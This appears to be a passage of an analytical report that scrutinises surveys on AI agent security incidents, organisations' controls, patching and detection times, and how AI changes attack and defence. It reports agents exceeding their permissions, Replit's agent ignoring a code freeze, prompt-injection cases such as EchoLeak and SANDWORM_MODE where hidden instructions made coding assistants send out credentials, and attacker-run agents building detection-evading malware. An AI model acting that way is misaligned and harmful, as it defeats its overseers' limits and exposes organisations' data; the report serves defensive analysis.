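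Surveying only AI adopters raises the figures further. EMA surveyed only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, whereas 46% of NeuralTrust's respondents had not started adopting them. If all of NeuralTrust's incidents occurred at organisations that had started, the share among them would be 36%, nearly twice the published 19.5%. Some incidents must also have come from pilots or unofficial use, because only 14% of respondents had agents in production or were scaling them up.

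ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* reports another 2026 survey, in which the Ponemon Institute found that 38% of respondents' organisations had fully or partly adopted agentic AI. Applying EMA's 29% to that 38%, and assuming no incidents among non-adopters, gives 11% of all organisations, which is close to the AI Index and McKinsey's 8%. The calculation is rough, since it combines different samples and EMA's figure has no stated time limit, but it shows that the 8% and 65% figures don't necessarily contradict each other.

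ServiceNow's 88% is harder to accept as a figure for UK firms in general. According to DSIT, only 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI in late 2025. ServiceNow presumably polled larger companies, but DSIT found that only 69% of large businesses had experienced any cyber breach or attack in a year, including phishing emails. AI adoption grew rapidly in the year between the two surveys, and ServiceNow's figure may include agents' own mistakes, which a survey of cyber attacks could miss. Even so, the 88% describes only the firms ServiceNow polled.

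The respondent's job probably matters as well. A security manager handles events that a colleague in charge of AI investment may never hear about. But job titles alone don't explain the spread, because NeuralTrust got 19.5% from security leaders while Gravitee got 88% from technology executives.

Some headlines also claim more than the survey answers support. NeuralTrust asked about a "security incident", but its summary describes organisations that answered yes as having had a "breach". Zenity's chief executive said agents routinely exceed their permissions at nine in ten organisations. In the survey, 53% had experienced this and 8% said it never happened, so the nine-in-ten figure appears to include everyone who did not answer "never".

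### The case for the higher figures

The low figure could still be an underestimate. Many incidents stay private. DSIT found that only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one outside the organisation. A confidential survey can include incidents that were not reported externally, so a high survey figure is compatible with the small number of security incidents in the public databases.

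News of an incident may not reach the executives who answer surveys, either. In DSIT's survey, 81% of businesses informed their directors after a breach or attack. If executives heard about AI incidents as often, the 8% in the AI Index and McKinsey survey would imply a true share of about 10%. Executives probably hear about a smaller proportion of AI incidents, especially brief ones that a technical team fixes itself. But this would explain the gap with the vendors' surveys only if executives missed most AI incidents.

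Security teams also miss some agent activity. Only 16% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had low or no confidence. In the survey for Token Security, 82% of organisations had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about. Organisations can't report incidents involving agents they haven't found. In EMA's survey, seven organisations usually first learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner.

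Near misses and suspected incidents also create work for security teams. A team has to investigate a suspected data leak to find out whether anything leaked, and it has to place new restrictions on an agent that nearly deleted a database. The broad figures may therefore reflect security teams' workload better than the 8% does, although they overstate how many organisations suffered harm.

### Which comparisons over time are valid

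Measuring a trend requires asking comparable samples the same question. DSIT follows this rule in its survey, which uses a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses, weighted to match the business population. It compares years only where the questions are the same or very similar, and reports a difference only if it is statistically significant. After major changes to its cyber crime questions for 2023/2024, DSIT stopped comparing the answers with those from earlier years.

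The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) calls the statistics clear and insightful, but recommends that DSIT state margins of error more plainly. None of the vendors' announcements gives a margin of error. In DSIT's figures, the share of businesses with a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% in 2024/2025 and stayed there in 2025/2026. The survey's new questions on AI cover use and risk management, so this trend can't be used as a measure of AI security incidents.

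The Cloud Security Alliance's two figures, 47% and 65%, come from different questionnaires with different sponsors, so the difference between them may not reflect real growth. The Alliance collected answers to the first survey in September and November 2025 and to the second in January 2026. Both surveys asked about the preceding year, so their periods overlap by eight to ten months. For the rise to be real, at least 18% of organisations would have had to experience their first incident in a year during the few months that only the second survey covered.

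Gravitee's figures, by contrast, fell from 88% to 52%. Shadow AI Watch dates the earlier survey to December 2025, and DIGIT reported the later one in November 2026. A real fall of this size would be surprising, because Gravitee also found that the share of organisations running more than 150 agents had risen from 7% to 16% since April. It is more likely that the figures fell because the earlier one included suspected incidents and the later one apparently did not.

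The two surveys by the AI Index and McKinsey offer a better comparison because both used the same question. But the second sample was a third smaller and covered a narrower range of jobs. The results rule out a very large increase among the kinds of organisations surveyed, but not a moderate one.

The most useful figures on attacks against AI systems come from IBM's breach study, in which the same institute examined about 600 breached organisations in each of two consecutive years. The share reporting a breach of AI models or applications rose from 13% to over 20%. If the samples were random, chance alone would be unlikely to explain a rise that large. But in the first year another 8% did not know whether attackers had compromised their AI, so better detection could account for much of the increase. Because the study covers only breached organisations, it shows that a growing share of victims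 report breaches of AI systems, but not how many organisations are breached.

IBM reports a 56% increase in attacks that use AI, to one in four, which matches a rise from 16% to 25%. However, its 2025 announcement gives the 16% as a share of all the breaches studied, while its 2026 announcement gives the 25% as a share of *malicious* breaches. If the denominator changed, part of the increase comes from leaving out breaches caused by accidents and system failures.

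## Which security controls organisations have for AI agents

Security controls for agents build on one another. An organisation can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about, or investigate one whose actions it never recorded. Most figures on how many organisations have each control come from vendor-funded surveys, as the incident figures do, and they vary just as much with how the questions are worded.

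### An inventory of agents

An inventory lists every agent in use, with its owner, its purpose, and the systems and data it can reach. It helps the security team find forgotten agents, which may keep working credentials long after anyone stops monitoring them. Inventories go out of date quickly because employees can set up agents without telling the security team. Some organisations also have many agents to track. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that nearly 40% of the 202 organisations in EMA's survey were running more than 20 distinct agents.

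Few organisations seem to have a complete list of their AI agents. The data-security company Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 leaders, and 23% reported full visibility of their agents, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), from the identity-software company Okta, covers more than 300 security executives, fewer than half of whom could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were authorised to do.

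Ownership of agents is often unclear too. In one Cloud Security Alliance survey of more than 400 professionals, only 15% said at least 76% of their agents had a defined owner, and 54% reported having between one and 100 unsanctioned agents.

### Identity and least privilege

Each agent needs its own account and only the permissions that its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. An attacker who hijacks an agent that can read one mailbox gets access only to that mailbox, whereas hijacking an agent with an administrator's account could expose the whole company. Least privilege doesn't prevent hijacking, and a hijacked email assistant could still expose the email it needs to read.

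Many agents use an employee's account or a shared one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations* covers a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which found that over two-thirds of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, which sells access controls for software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

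According to Cequence, 94% of respondents to EMA's survey were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. At least 61% were therefore confident without having this control. Organisations without it relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Those that never review the permissions cannot know whether they match what the agents need.

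Permissions can also fail when an agent uses them. Security Magazine reports from the same survey that 34% of organisations check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action, while 14% let agents connect to outside tools and data without restriction. SecurityBrief UK also identifies credentials left over from abandoned pilots as a weakness.

An allow-list specifies which systems and data an agent may use and which actions it may take. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so it holds even when the agent misbehaves. Guardrails, the instructions and constraints built into the AI, depend on the AI following them. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that in a survey for the security vendor Illumio, only a quarter of respondents named defining permitted actions as one of their two main controls, making it the lowest-ranked control. The share using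 allow-lists may be higher, because respondents could name only two controls.

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that friction keeps organisations from restricting agents. They plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, he said, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has an interest in this argument because it sells products that limit what systems can reach. But the difficulty is real, because an agent's owner may not know in advance which steps the agent will take.

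### Approval of consequential actions

Human approval requires a person to confirm certain actions, such as a payment or a deletion, before the agent can carry them out. It can stop harmful actions caused by an agent's mistakes or by an attacker's hidden instructions. The approval step has to be a technical barrier, because an agent can ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions, as Replit's agent did with the code freeze. Approval also depends on the approver's attention. Someone who approves 200 requests a day at ten seconds each spends about 33 minutes on them and could easily miss a harmful one.

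Illumio's survey, published in October 2026, covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Zorz reports that 70% had handed over to AI some work "that would have required human approval a year ago". An organisation could answer yes if it had handed over one minor decision while people still approved every payment, so the figure does not show that 70% let agents act without human sign-off in general.

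Other questions about approval produced quite different figures. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs. Only 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, while 26% said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards. A further 11% said humans step in only when alerted, and 20% did not know.

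*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Depending on the type of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. In the same survey, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and the same share said AI projects needed faster authorisation.

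Security teams appear more cautious with their own tools. The security vendor Darktrace found that 70% of them let AI act only with human approval, while 14% let it act independently. In IT operations, 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*).

These results are compatible with Illumio's 70%, because a company can delegate routine decisions to AI and still require human approval for risky ones. In Illumio's survey, only 29% of respondents were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes unsupervised, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

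### Testing before release

Organisations can test an agent before release by attacking it as an outsider would, for instance by hiding an instruction in an email to see whether the agent obeys it. They can also give it conflicting orders, or make one of its tools fail, to see whether it does damage without an attacker. These tests find flaws before real data is at risk, but the results apply only to the version tested, because a new model or an extra tool can introduce new flaws.

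Safety tests under normal use can miss weaknesses that appear under attack. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark under standard use, but that every model tested did worse against prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. The benchmark tests models, so it doesn't show how well a company has secured an agent built on one.

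Good figures on how many organisations test their AI agents with simulated attacks are hard to find. The closest is from Illumio's survey, in which 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The missing safeguards could be of any kind, and some of these organisations may have tested their tools anyway.

### Logging

A detailed log lets investigators reconstruct what an agent did. Logging doesn't prevent attacks by itself, and it helps detect one only if a person or program examines the records in time. Logs are less useful when accounts are shared, because they can't show who acted.

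In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed visibility without being able to audit everything. "Every action" is a demanding standard, because an organisation that did not log one minor agent should have answered no.

News coverage often pairs the 49% that could audit every action with the 70% that had delegated decisions. If both percentages cover all 1,100 respondents, the published figures show only that between 21% and 51% of organisations had delegated decisions and could not audit every action. Similarly, 43% of respondents to ISACA's poll had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, while 27% had low confidence or none.

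### A rehearsed response plan

A response plan for agents should specify who can stop an agent, how to revoke its credentials, how to preserve its memory as evidence and how to restore damaged data. Such a plan limits how long an incident lasts and how far it spreads. Plans often fail because of practical details, such as a night shift that lacks the authority to shut an agent down, and rehearsals expose these problems before a real incident.

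In ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity* survey of more than 1,800 security professionals worldwide, 64% said their organisation had not run an AI incident response exercise. The most quoted figure is 71%, which *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) presents as a general finding. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) shows that this figure covers only the 494 European respondents. Together, the two figures imply a share of about 61% outside Europe.

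Only 8% of the worldwide sample regularly run exercises for AI incidents, while 17% include AI incidents in broader cyber exercises. 48% said their organisation had no playbook for AI incidents or they didn't know whether it had one. The scenarios Hinton lists are data exposure through AI systems, AI-enabled phishing or fraud, and employees misusing generative AI, so an organisation could rehearse all of them without practising how to stop an agent.

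ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals* (2026) found that 56% of respondents did not know whether their organisation could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, while 32% believed it could and 7% said it would take longer. The survey also found that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI systems down. Some respondents work in audit or privacy and might not need to know, so these answers don't prove that the process is missing. But many respondents would have known if their organisation regularly practised shutting AI systems down.

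Security Magazine reports that 32% of the 202 organisations EMA surveyed could detect and quarantine an agent's out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual steps.

### Changes between 2024 and 2025

The AI Index and McKinsey survey is one of the few sources with data on controls from two consecutive years. Its figures cover responsible AI, a broad term for practices meant to keep AI safe, fair and reliable.

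| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with no responsible AI policies | 24% | 11% |
| Average maturity on a four-point scale | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Respondents who consider cybersecurity a relevant AI risk | 66% | 72% |
| Organisations actively mitigating cybersecurity risk | 53% | 61% |

All four measures improved, but the second sample's narrower range of jobs could explain part of this, because specialists in AI governance and risk are more likely to work at organisations that have policies.

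The policy figure also comes from a question about the *effects* of responsible AI policies, with "have not implemented" as one possible answer. Stanford HAI calculated the percentages only from respondents who chose at least one answer. Policies also became more common in ISACA's poll, but its figures are less favourable. The share with a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, when 25% still had no active policy.

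On the maturity scale, level 2 means that an organisation is still integrating its practices, and level 3 means that all the necessary practices are in place, so an average of 2.3 is well short of complete. McKinsey added a dimension to the second survey, agentic AI governance and controls, in which only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 or higher. If this dimension scored below the others, it lowered the average, and the original dimensions improved by more than 0.3.

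The first year's regional scores are also inconsistent. McKinsey originally gave the United States 2.4, but Stanford HAI's chart shows 2.1 for North America that year. Canada would have to score very low to account for the gap, so McKinsey may have recalculated the scores.

The share of organisations mitigating cybersecurity risk rose by eight percentage points, more than would be likely by chance in random samples of this size. But the gap between the share that considered the risk relevant and the share acting on it narrowed only from 13 points to 11. Far fewer organisations were working on autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, a risk the survey added in 2025 that is closer to the problem of securing agents. For this risk, 44% of organisations considered it relevant and 29% were actively mitigating it, a gap of 15 points.

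### Did incident responses get worse?

While these measures improved, the share of organisations rating their response to AI incidents "excellent" fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025. According to McKinsey, the ratings came only from respondents whose organisations had experienced incidents, about 8% of the sample. The percentages are again consistent with groups of 64 organisations in 2024 and 38 in 2025.

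| Rating of own response | 2024 | Implied organisations | 2025 | Implied organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 28% | 18 | 18% | 7 |
| Good | 39% | 25 | 24% | 9 |
| Satisfactory | 19% | 12 | 32% | 12 |
| Needs improvement | 13% | 8 | 21% | 8 |
| Insufficient | 2% | 1 | 5% | 2 |

Seven of the 38 organisations rated their response excellent. At the earlier rate of 28%, 11 would have done so, and a difference of four organisations could easily be chance. The 25-point fall in "good" and "excellent" combined is less likely to be chance. If the samples were random, its 95% confidence interval would be about 6 to 45 points.

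McKinsey interprets the lower ratings as a sign that preparedness is not keeping pace with more complex systems. That is plausible, since an agent's mistake can be much harder to trace and undo than a chatbot's wrong answer. But organisations may instead have become better at judging themselves. Teams may rate any recovery as excellent until they have written a plan, tried to follow it and seen what went wrong.

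The change in respondents makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, because specialists in AI governance notice faults that a finance or legal executive would miss. But the specialists may be rating their own work, which would give them a reason to be generous. The ratings alone don't show that responses got worse. Settling the question would require the same organisations' records of how long they took to detect, contain and repair incidents in both years.

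### Why a policy is weak evidence of a working control

A responsible AI policy may deal mainly with fairness and not cover an agent's permissions at all. Even a precise rule has no effect on an agent unless someone builds it into the system. Employees can also knowingly ignore a policy. In a survey reported by Pogorelec, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company said, "I do upload our business and company information to my AI app", and acknowledged understanding the security implications.

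Opinions about whether policies work are also weak evidence. In the AI Index and McKinsey survey, the share of respondents crediting their policies with fewer incidents rose from 17% to 25%, but the share of organisations reporting an incident stayed at 8%. The same problem exists in cybersecurity generally. Digital IT News' *2026 CISO Survey* (2026) reports that 99% of the more than 600 senior decision-makers surveyed by the incident-response company Sygnia had formal response plans, but 73% said they would not be fully ready for a significant attack the next day.

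An audit provides stronger evidence if it compares the written rules with the systems' actual settings. To check least privilege, an auditor could pick agents at random and compare what each one is allowed to do with what it has done over the past three months. Permissions that an agent didn't use in that time are candidates for removal. The sample size matters. If 10% of a large company's agents had excessive permissions, a random sample of 30 agents would include none of them about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

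Exercises test people's decisions as well as the technology. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test despite an alert. An audit would have found that the monitor worked, but an unannounced drill could have shown whether staff would act on its alerts and how many minutes they needed to cut off an agent's access.

Attack tests need many attempts because a language model may refuse an injected instruction once and follow it the next time. If an injection works in 2% of attempts, a single test would miss the flaw 98% of the time. An attacker who sent 100 emails containing it would have an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. A useful test result therefore includes the number of attempts, the number that succeeded, and the agent's version and permissions.

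Hinton notes that insurers already ask on their application forms whether a company has tested its backups, not only whether it has any. But insurers wrote their questions about response plans for conventional incidents, so a company can truthfully report a tested plan without having rehearsed an AI incident.

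## How quickly flaws are found, exploited and repaired

Even a good control fails if it is put in place after the attacker gets in. For a software flaw, the outcome depends on the order and timing of seven events. Someone discovers the flaw, and someone discloses it, privately to the vendor or in public. An attacker exploits it by using it against a real target. The vendor issues a patch (a corrected version of the software), and each customer then installs it. If an attacker got in first, the victim has to detect the intrusion and contain it by cutting off the attacker's access.

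Flaws are not always found, exploited and repaired in that order. In a zero-day attack, for example, exploitation begins before the vendor knows about the flaw. An organisation's main concern is whether it installs the patch before somebody uses the flaw against it. A late patch prevents further use of the flaw, but it does not remove an attacker who is already in the organisation's systems.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the details became public, but customers of Ivanti Sentry, a gateway that connects employees' phones to company systems, were less fortunate in June 2026. Attackers exploited a flaw in the gateway within 24 hours of the publication of a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack), according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the security company's review of its own casework and other firms' findings. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had just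 cut its patching deadline for the most dangerous flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason.

The last three rows of this timeline are hypothetical. They show when an organisation would finish patching if it started on the day CISA listed the flaw.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June | CISA sets the three-day deadline |
| By 12 June | Attackers exploit the flaw |
| 12 June | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities |
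| 15 June | An organisation that needs three days finishes patching |
| 21 June | An organisation that needs nine days finishes patching |
| 25 July | An organisation that needs 43 days finishes patching |

An attack on 12 June would have come before any of the three organisations had patched the flaw, even the one that met the new deadline. Nine days and 43 days are both recent median patching times, but they were measured in different ways.

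### How long patching takes

The 43-day figure comes from Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 data breaches. The patching data behind that figure cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). The nine-day figure comes from Qualys, which sells tools for finding and patching flaws and supplied data to Verizon. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives Qualys's own analysis. The usual source for detection times is Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which is based on the intrusions that Google's incident-response business investigated in 2025.

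All the patching figures in the table concern flaws in CISA's catalogue, which attackers are already known to use.

| Measure | Latest | Year before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 31% | 20% | CyberScoop, from Verizon |
| Flaws to patch per organisation, median | 16 | 11 | CyberScoop, from Verizon |
| Flaws that organisations fully fixed | 26% | 38% | Verizon |
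| Time to fix a flaw fully, median | 43 days | 32 days | Verizon |
| Time to fix one instance of a flaw, median | 9 days | 9 days | Abbasi |
| Instances still open after 28 days | 35% | 27% | Abbasi |
| Time from intrusion to detection, median | 14 days | 11 days | Mandiant |
| Intrusions that the victim detected first | 52% | 43% | Mandiant |

The two patching medians differ because Verizon appears to measure how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on every affected system, while Qualys counts each system separately. A company might patch most of its laptops in the first week but need another month to patch an old server that it can't easily switch off, and until then an attacker could still exploit the flaw there.

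The median of 43 days probably understates the delay. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, and the median presumably excludes the rest.

Security teams did at least as much work in 2025 as before. The number of instances in Qualys's data rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Combined with the shares still open after 28 days, these totals imply that organisations closed about 343 million instances within four weeks, up from 216 million, but the number they left open rose from 80 million to 185 million. Verizon's figures suggest that the typical organisation fixed about as many flaws as before, since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 both come to about four. This estimate is rough because it multiplies an overall share by a median.

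The data do not establish Abbasi's conclusion that adding staff, tools or processes cannot close the gap and that organisations need automated repair, which Qualys promotes. In the same series, patching got faster in 2023 and again in 2024, then slowed to 2023 levels in 2025. The one-year slowdown shows that the workload grew faster than the repairs, but it is not evidence of a permanent limit. Some of the growth in instances may also come from Qualys scanning more machines.

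### Exploitation before the patch

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days, which means that exploitation begins on average a week before the vendor releases a patch. Kutscher takes this to mean that attackers routinely get in before a patch exists.

A mean can't show that, because a few extreme cases can determine it. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth flaw 97 days before it. The mean is then:

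(9 × 3 − 97) ÷ 10 = −7 days

In this example, a customer who patched within two days would have been safe from nine of the ten flaws. Fast patching does not protect against zero-days, so for those the organisation has to rely on limiting what an intruder can reach and on detecting the intrusion.

Publication dates in CVE records are not always reliable. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that the errors come from a legacy system, which MITRE plans to retire in 2027. An error of a day or two would hardly matter for a 43-day median, but it could make an attack that came 24 hours after publication appear to have come before it.

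### Detection and containment

Mandiant calls the time between an intrusion and its detection "dwell time". The median rose from 11 to 14 days, which Mandiant attributes largely to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans obtaining remote IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of intruder try to stay hidden, and both had a median dwell time of 122 days. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that defenders became slower at spotting the same attacks. Victims also detected more of the intrusions themselves.

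In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Those detections may shorten the median time to detection, but they come too late to be of much use.

Organisations can also discover an intrusion after they have deleted the logs that would show how the intruder got in. Intruders using Brickstorm, a program that gives attackers hidden access to network equipment, went undetected for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days.

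Good figures for containment are harder to find, but the time available for it has shrunk. Criminal groups often specialise, with one group breaking in and another stealing data or deploying ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may still wait before acting, so the figure does not measure how quickly victims lose data. But security teams can no longer count on having several hours after a minor alert before the attack escalates.

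Organisational procedure can take much longer than the technical work. Sophos describes an AI-assisted investigation that produces a recommended containment step within minutes, but the customer's rules then require a change ticket, a maintenance window and a wait of up to 48 hours.

These medians measure how fast organisations handle intrusions and flaws in general, and none separates out attacks on AI systems. But a team that needs six weeks to patch a familiar server is unlikely to be much quicker to patch a newly installed AI agent.

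### Twice as many flaws in a year

The number of flaws to handle grew sharply in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records published by mid-November. The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

The pace also increased during the year. Zero Day Clock, another public tracker, had 57,883 records for the first eight months, or about 7,200 a month. If CVE.ICU counts the same way, the total rose by nearly 40,000 over the next ten weeks or so, or roughly 16,000 a month.

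The US National Vulnerability Database was already falling behind before this surge. Its analysts at NIST, the US standards institute, add severity scores and lists of affected products to each CVE record, which helps organisations decide what to patch first. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). But annual submissions had risen by 263% since 2020, and a backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing.

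In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to process every flaw in its database. It now prioritises those that could do the most widespread damage, and it moved unprocessed records from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled". None of these records covered flaws in CISA's catalogue, which NIST had always processed first. An organisation that relies on the database may have to work out for itself whether an unprocessed flaw affects its software. Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST asked in August for ideas on redesigning the database around AI and automation.

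Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in CVE records to people using AI to search for flaws. Many of those flaws presumably existed for years, so more records don't mean that software has become worse. His attribution is an expert judgement rather than a count. VulnCheck credited only 442 of the year's records, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, whose search programme is among the best known. Zero Day Clock points to another cause, the growing number of organisations that may issue CVE numbers.

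The total number of CVE records for 2026 is also a very poor measure of the security of AI products, because it includes flaws in all kinds of software. When AI finds a flaw in ordinary software, such as a web server, the flaw matters to everyone who runs that software, whether or not they use AI. Flaws in AI products matter to the organisations that deploy them, regardless of how they were found. LiteLLM, software that passes requests to language models, had such a flaw in 2026. Sophos reports that attackers exploited it within 36 hours and targeted databases containing the keys to customers' accounts with AI providers.

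### What AI has changed for attackers

Sophos's main finding is that AI makes familiar attacks faster but has produced few new kinds of attack. Its best evidence is a case from May 2026, in which an attacker left a development system on a device inside a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it against Sophos and CrowdStrike products on separate virtual machines. One agent set the rules, while others handled jobs such as documentation and testing. They produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 ways to avoid detection, and the attacker later deployed ransomware.

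The techniques were already known, and some came from articles on a security firm's blog. The agents cut weeks of trial and error to days. According to the agents' own records, they succeeded against almost every defence, but Sophos's analysts did not think the evidence fully supported this.

Verizon, using different data, similarly found that attackers typically used AI for techniques that already appeared in many malware programs, with a median of 55 known examples. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Mandiant likewise blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and system failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI.

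This evidence may understate the current threat. Verizon's and Mandiant's data end in 2025, before the strongest current models appeared, and Sophos cites a measurement by the UK's AI Security Institute that autonomous attack capability grew about sixfold in 18 months. AI use is also hard to prove after an attack. Sophos could document the agents' work only because the attacker left the system behind, and it believes that AI-assisted attacks are more common than any vendor can show.

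Speed alone can also change the result, because even an attack that uses no new techniques may arrive before the patch if it takes three days instead of three weeks.

### What AI has changed for defenders

Security teams have also adopted AI quickly. *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* (FM magazine, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 practitioners and 57 senior executives by the training company SANS Institute. It found that 78% of professionals actively used AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% a year earlier, but only 27% of practitioners called their deployment mature. Sophos cites a lower figure from the software company Splunk, which found that 40% of security chiefs used *generative* AI in their security functions. The SANS question was broader, and "AI" in security can include pattern-recognition tools that are many years old.

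The share of practitioners who reported significant AI shortcomings in detecting and responding to threats rose from 45% to 63%. This may reflect wider use rather than declining quality, since the share using AI also rose, from 50% to 78%, and more people could notice faults. If the 45% and 63% cover all respondents and only active users reported shortcomings, the share among users fell from 90% (45 ÷ 50) to 81% (63 ÷ 78), which is still very high. Two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year.

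AI helps most with investigation. Sophos finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, can do in minutes what takes an analyst hours if the attack follows a known pattern. Finding the attack in the first place is a different task because real attacks are so rare among the events that a monitoring system records. Sophos puts the proportion at close to one in ten billion. A detector that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless events would therefore raise about ten million false alarms for every real threat:

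10,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000,000

Sophos therefore uses several layers of simpler detectors first. In a two-week test, the detectors reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, fewer than 50 per organisation, which is few enough for people or reasoning models to examine.

AI can also find flaws before attackers do, but maintainers then have to check each report, including the wrong ones, before they can repair anything. In some open-source projects, reports now arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, such a backlog led to the closure of reporting programmes at cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and at HackerOne, a company that runs schemes to reward people for finding flaws.

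Formal verification proves mathematically that a program cannot fail in a particular way, so attackers cannot exploit that failure and defenders do not have to rush to repair it. It used to be too slow for most software. The proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. Each proof covers only the property it states. One, for example, rules out crashes from memory errors in single-threaded test programs for inputs up to a set size, but gives no protection against a stolen password or a badly configured server.

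### Why a patch does not cure prompt injection

An ordinary patch can remove a flaw permanently. The LiteLLM flaw, for example, was an SQL injection. Once a programmer makes the database treat input only as data, no wording can turn it into a command, and a tester can confirm the repair.

No comparable repair exists for prompt injection, because a language model does not separate data from commands. A vendor can block one route, such as the channel through which EchoLeak sent data out, train the model to refuse certain instructions, or add a filter. Attackers then look for another route or wording, as researchers did with Copilot after EchoLeak. Defences against prompt injection therefore need repeated updates, as spam filters do.

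Filters are still worth having. Sophos reports that models which reject requests outside an application's purpose cut the success rate of attacks to near zero on several public benchmarks. But these benchmarks use fixed sets of attacks, so they don't test for a real attacker who can see what fails and try something else.

Restricting an AI assistant's permissions limits the damage even when a prompt injection succeeds. In a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE, attackers published at least 19 software packages with names similar to those of legitimate developer tools. Hidden instructions in the packages made programmers' AI assistants fetch passwords and keys and send them out. An assistant without access to those credentials could not have sent them, even if it had followed the instructions.

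Sophos recommends a design in which the agent never sees a credential. The agent asks for a tool by name, and a separate program looks up the credential, makes the call in a fixed format and returns a cleaned result. The same program can enforce an allow-list of addresses. A hijacked agent can still misuse the tools it has, so irreversible actions also need a person's approval. These limits apply before anyone has discovered a flaw, so their success does not depend on how fast the organisation can patch.

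### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The argument that AI favours attackers rests on what happens after disclosure, when attackers can study a patch to learn what was wrong with the old version. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's threat researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare old and new versions than to search for zero-days. Each flaw that defenders find and fix with AI then creates another patch for attackers to study and customers to install. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI is cutting the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. The Ivanti and LiteLLM cases fit that claim, but two prominent cases can't establish how long exploitation typically takes.

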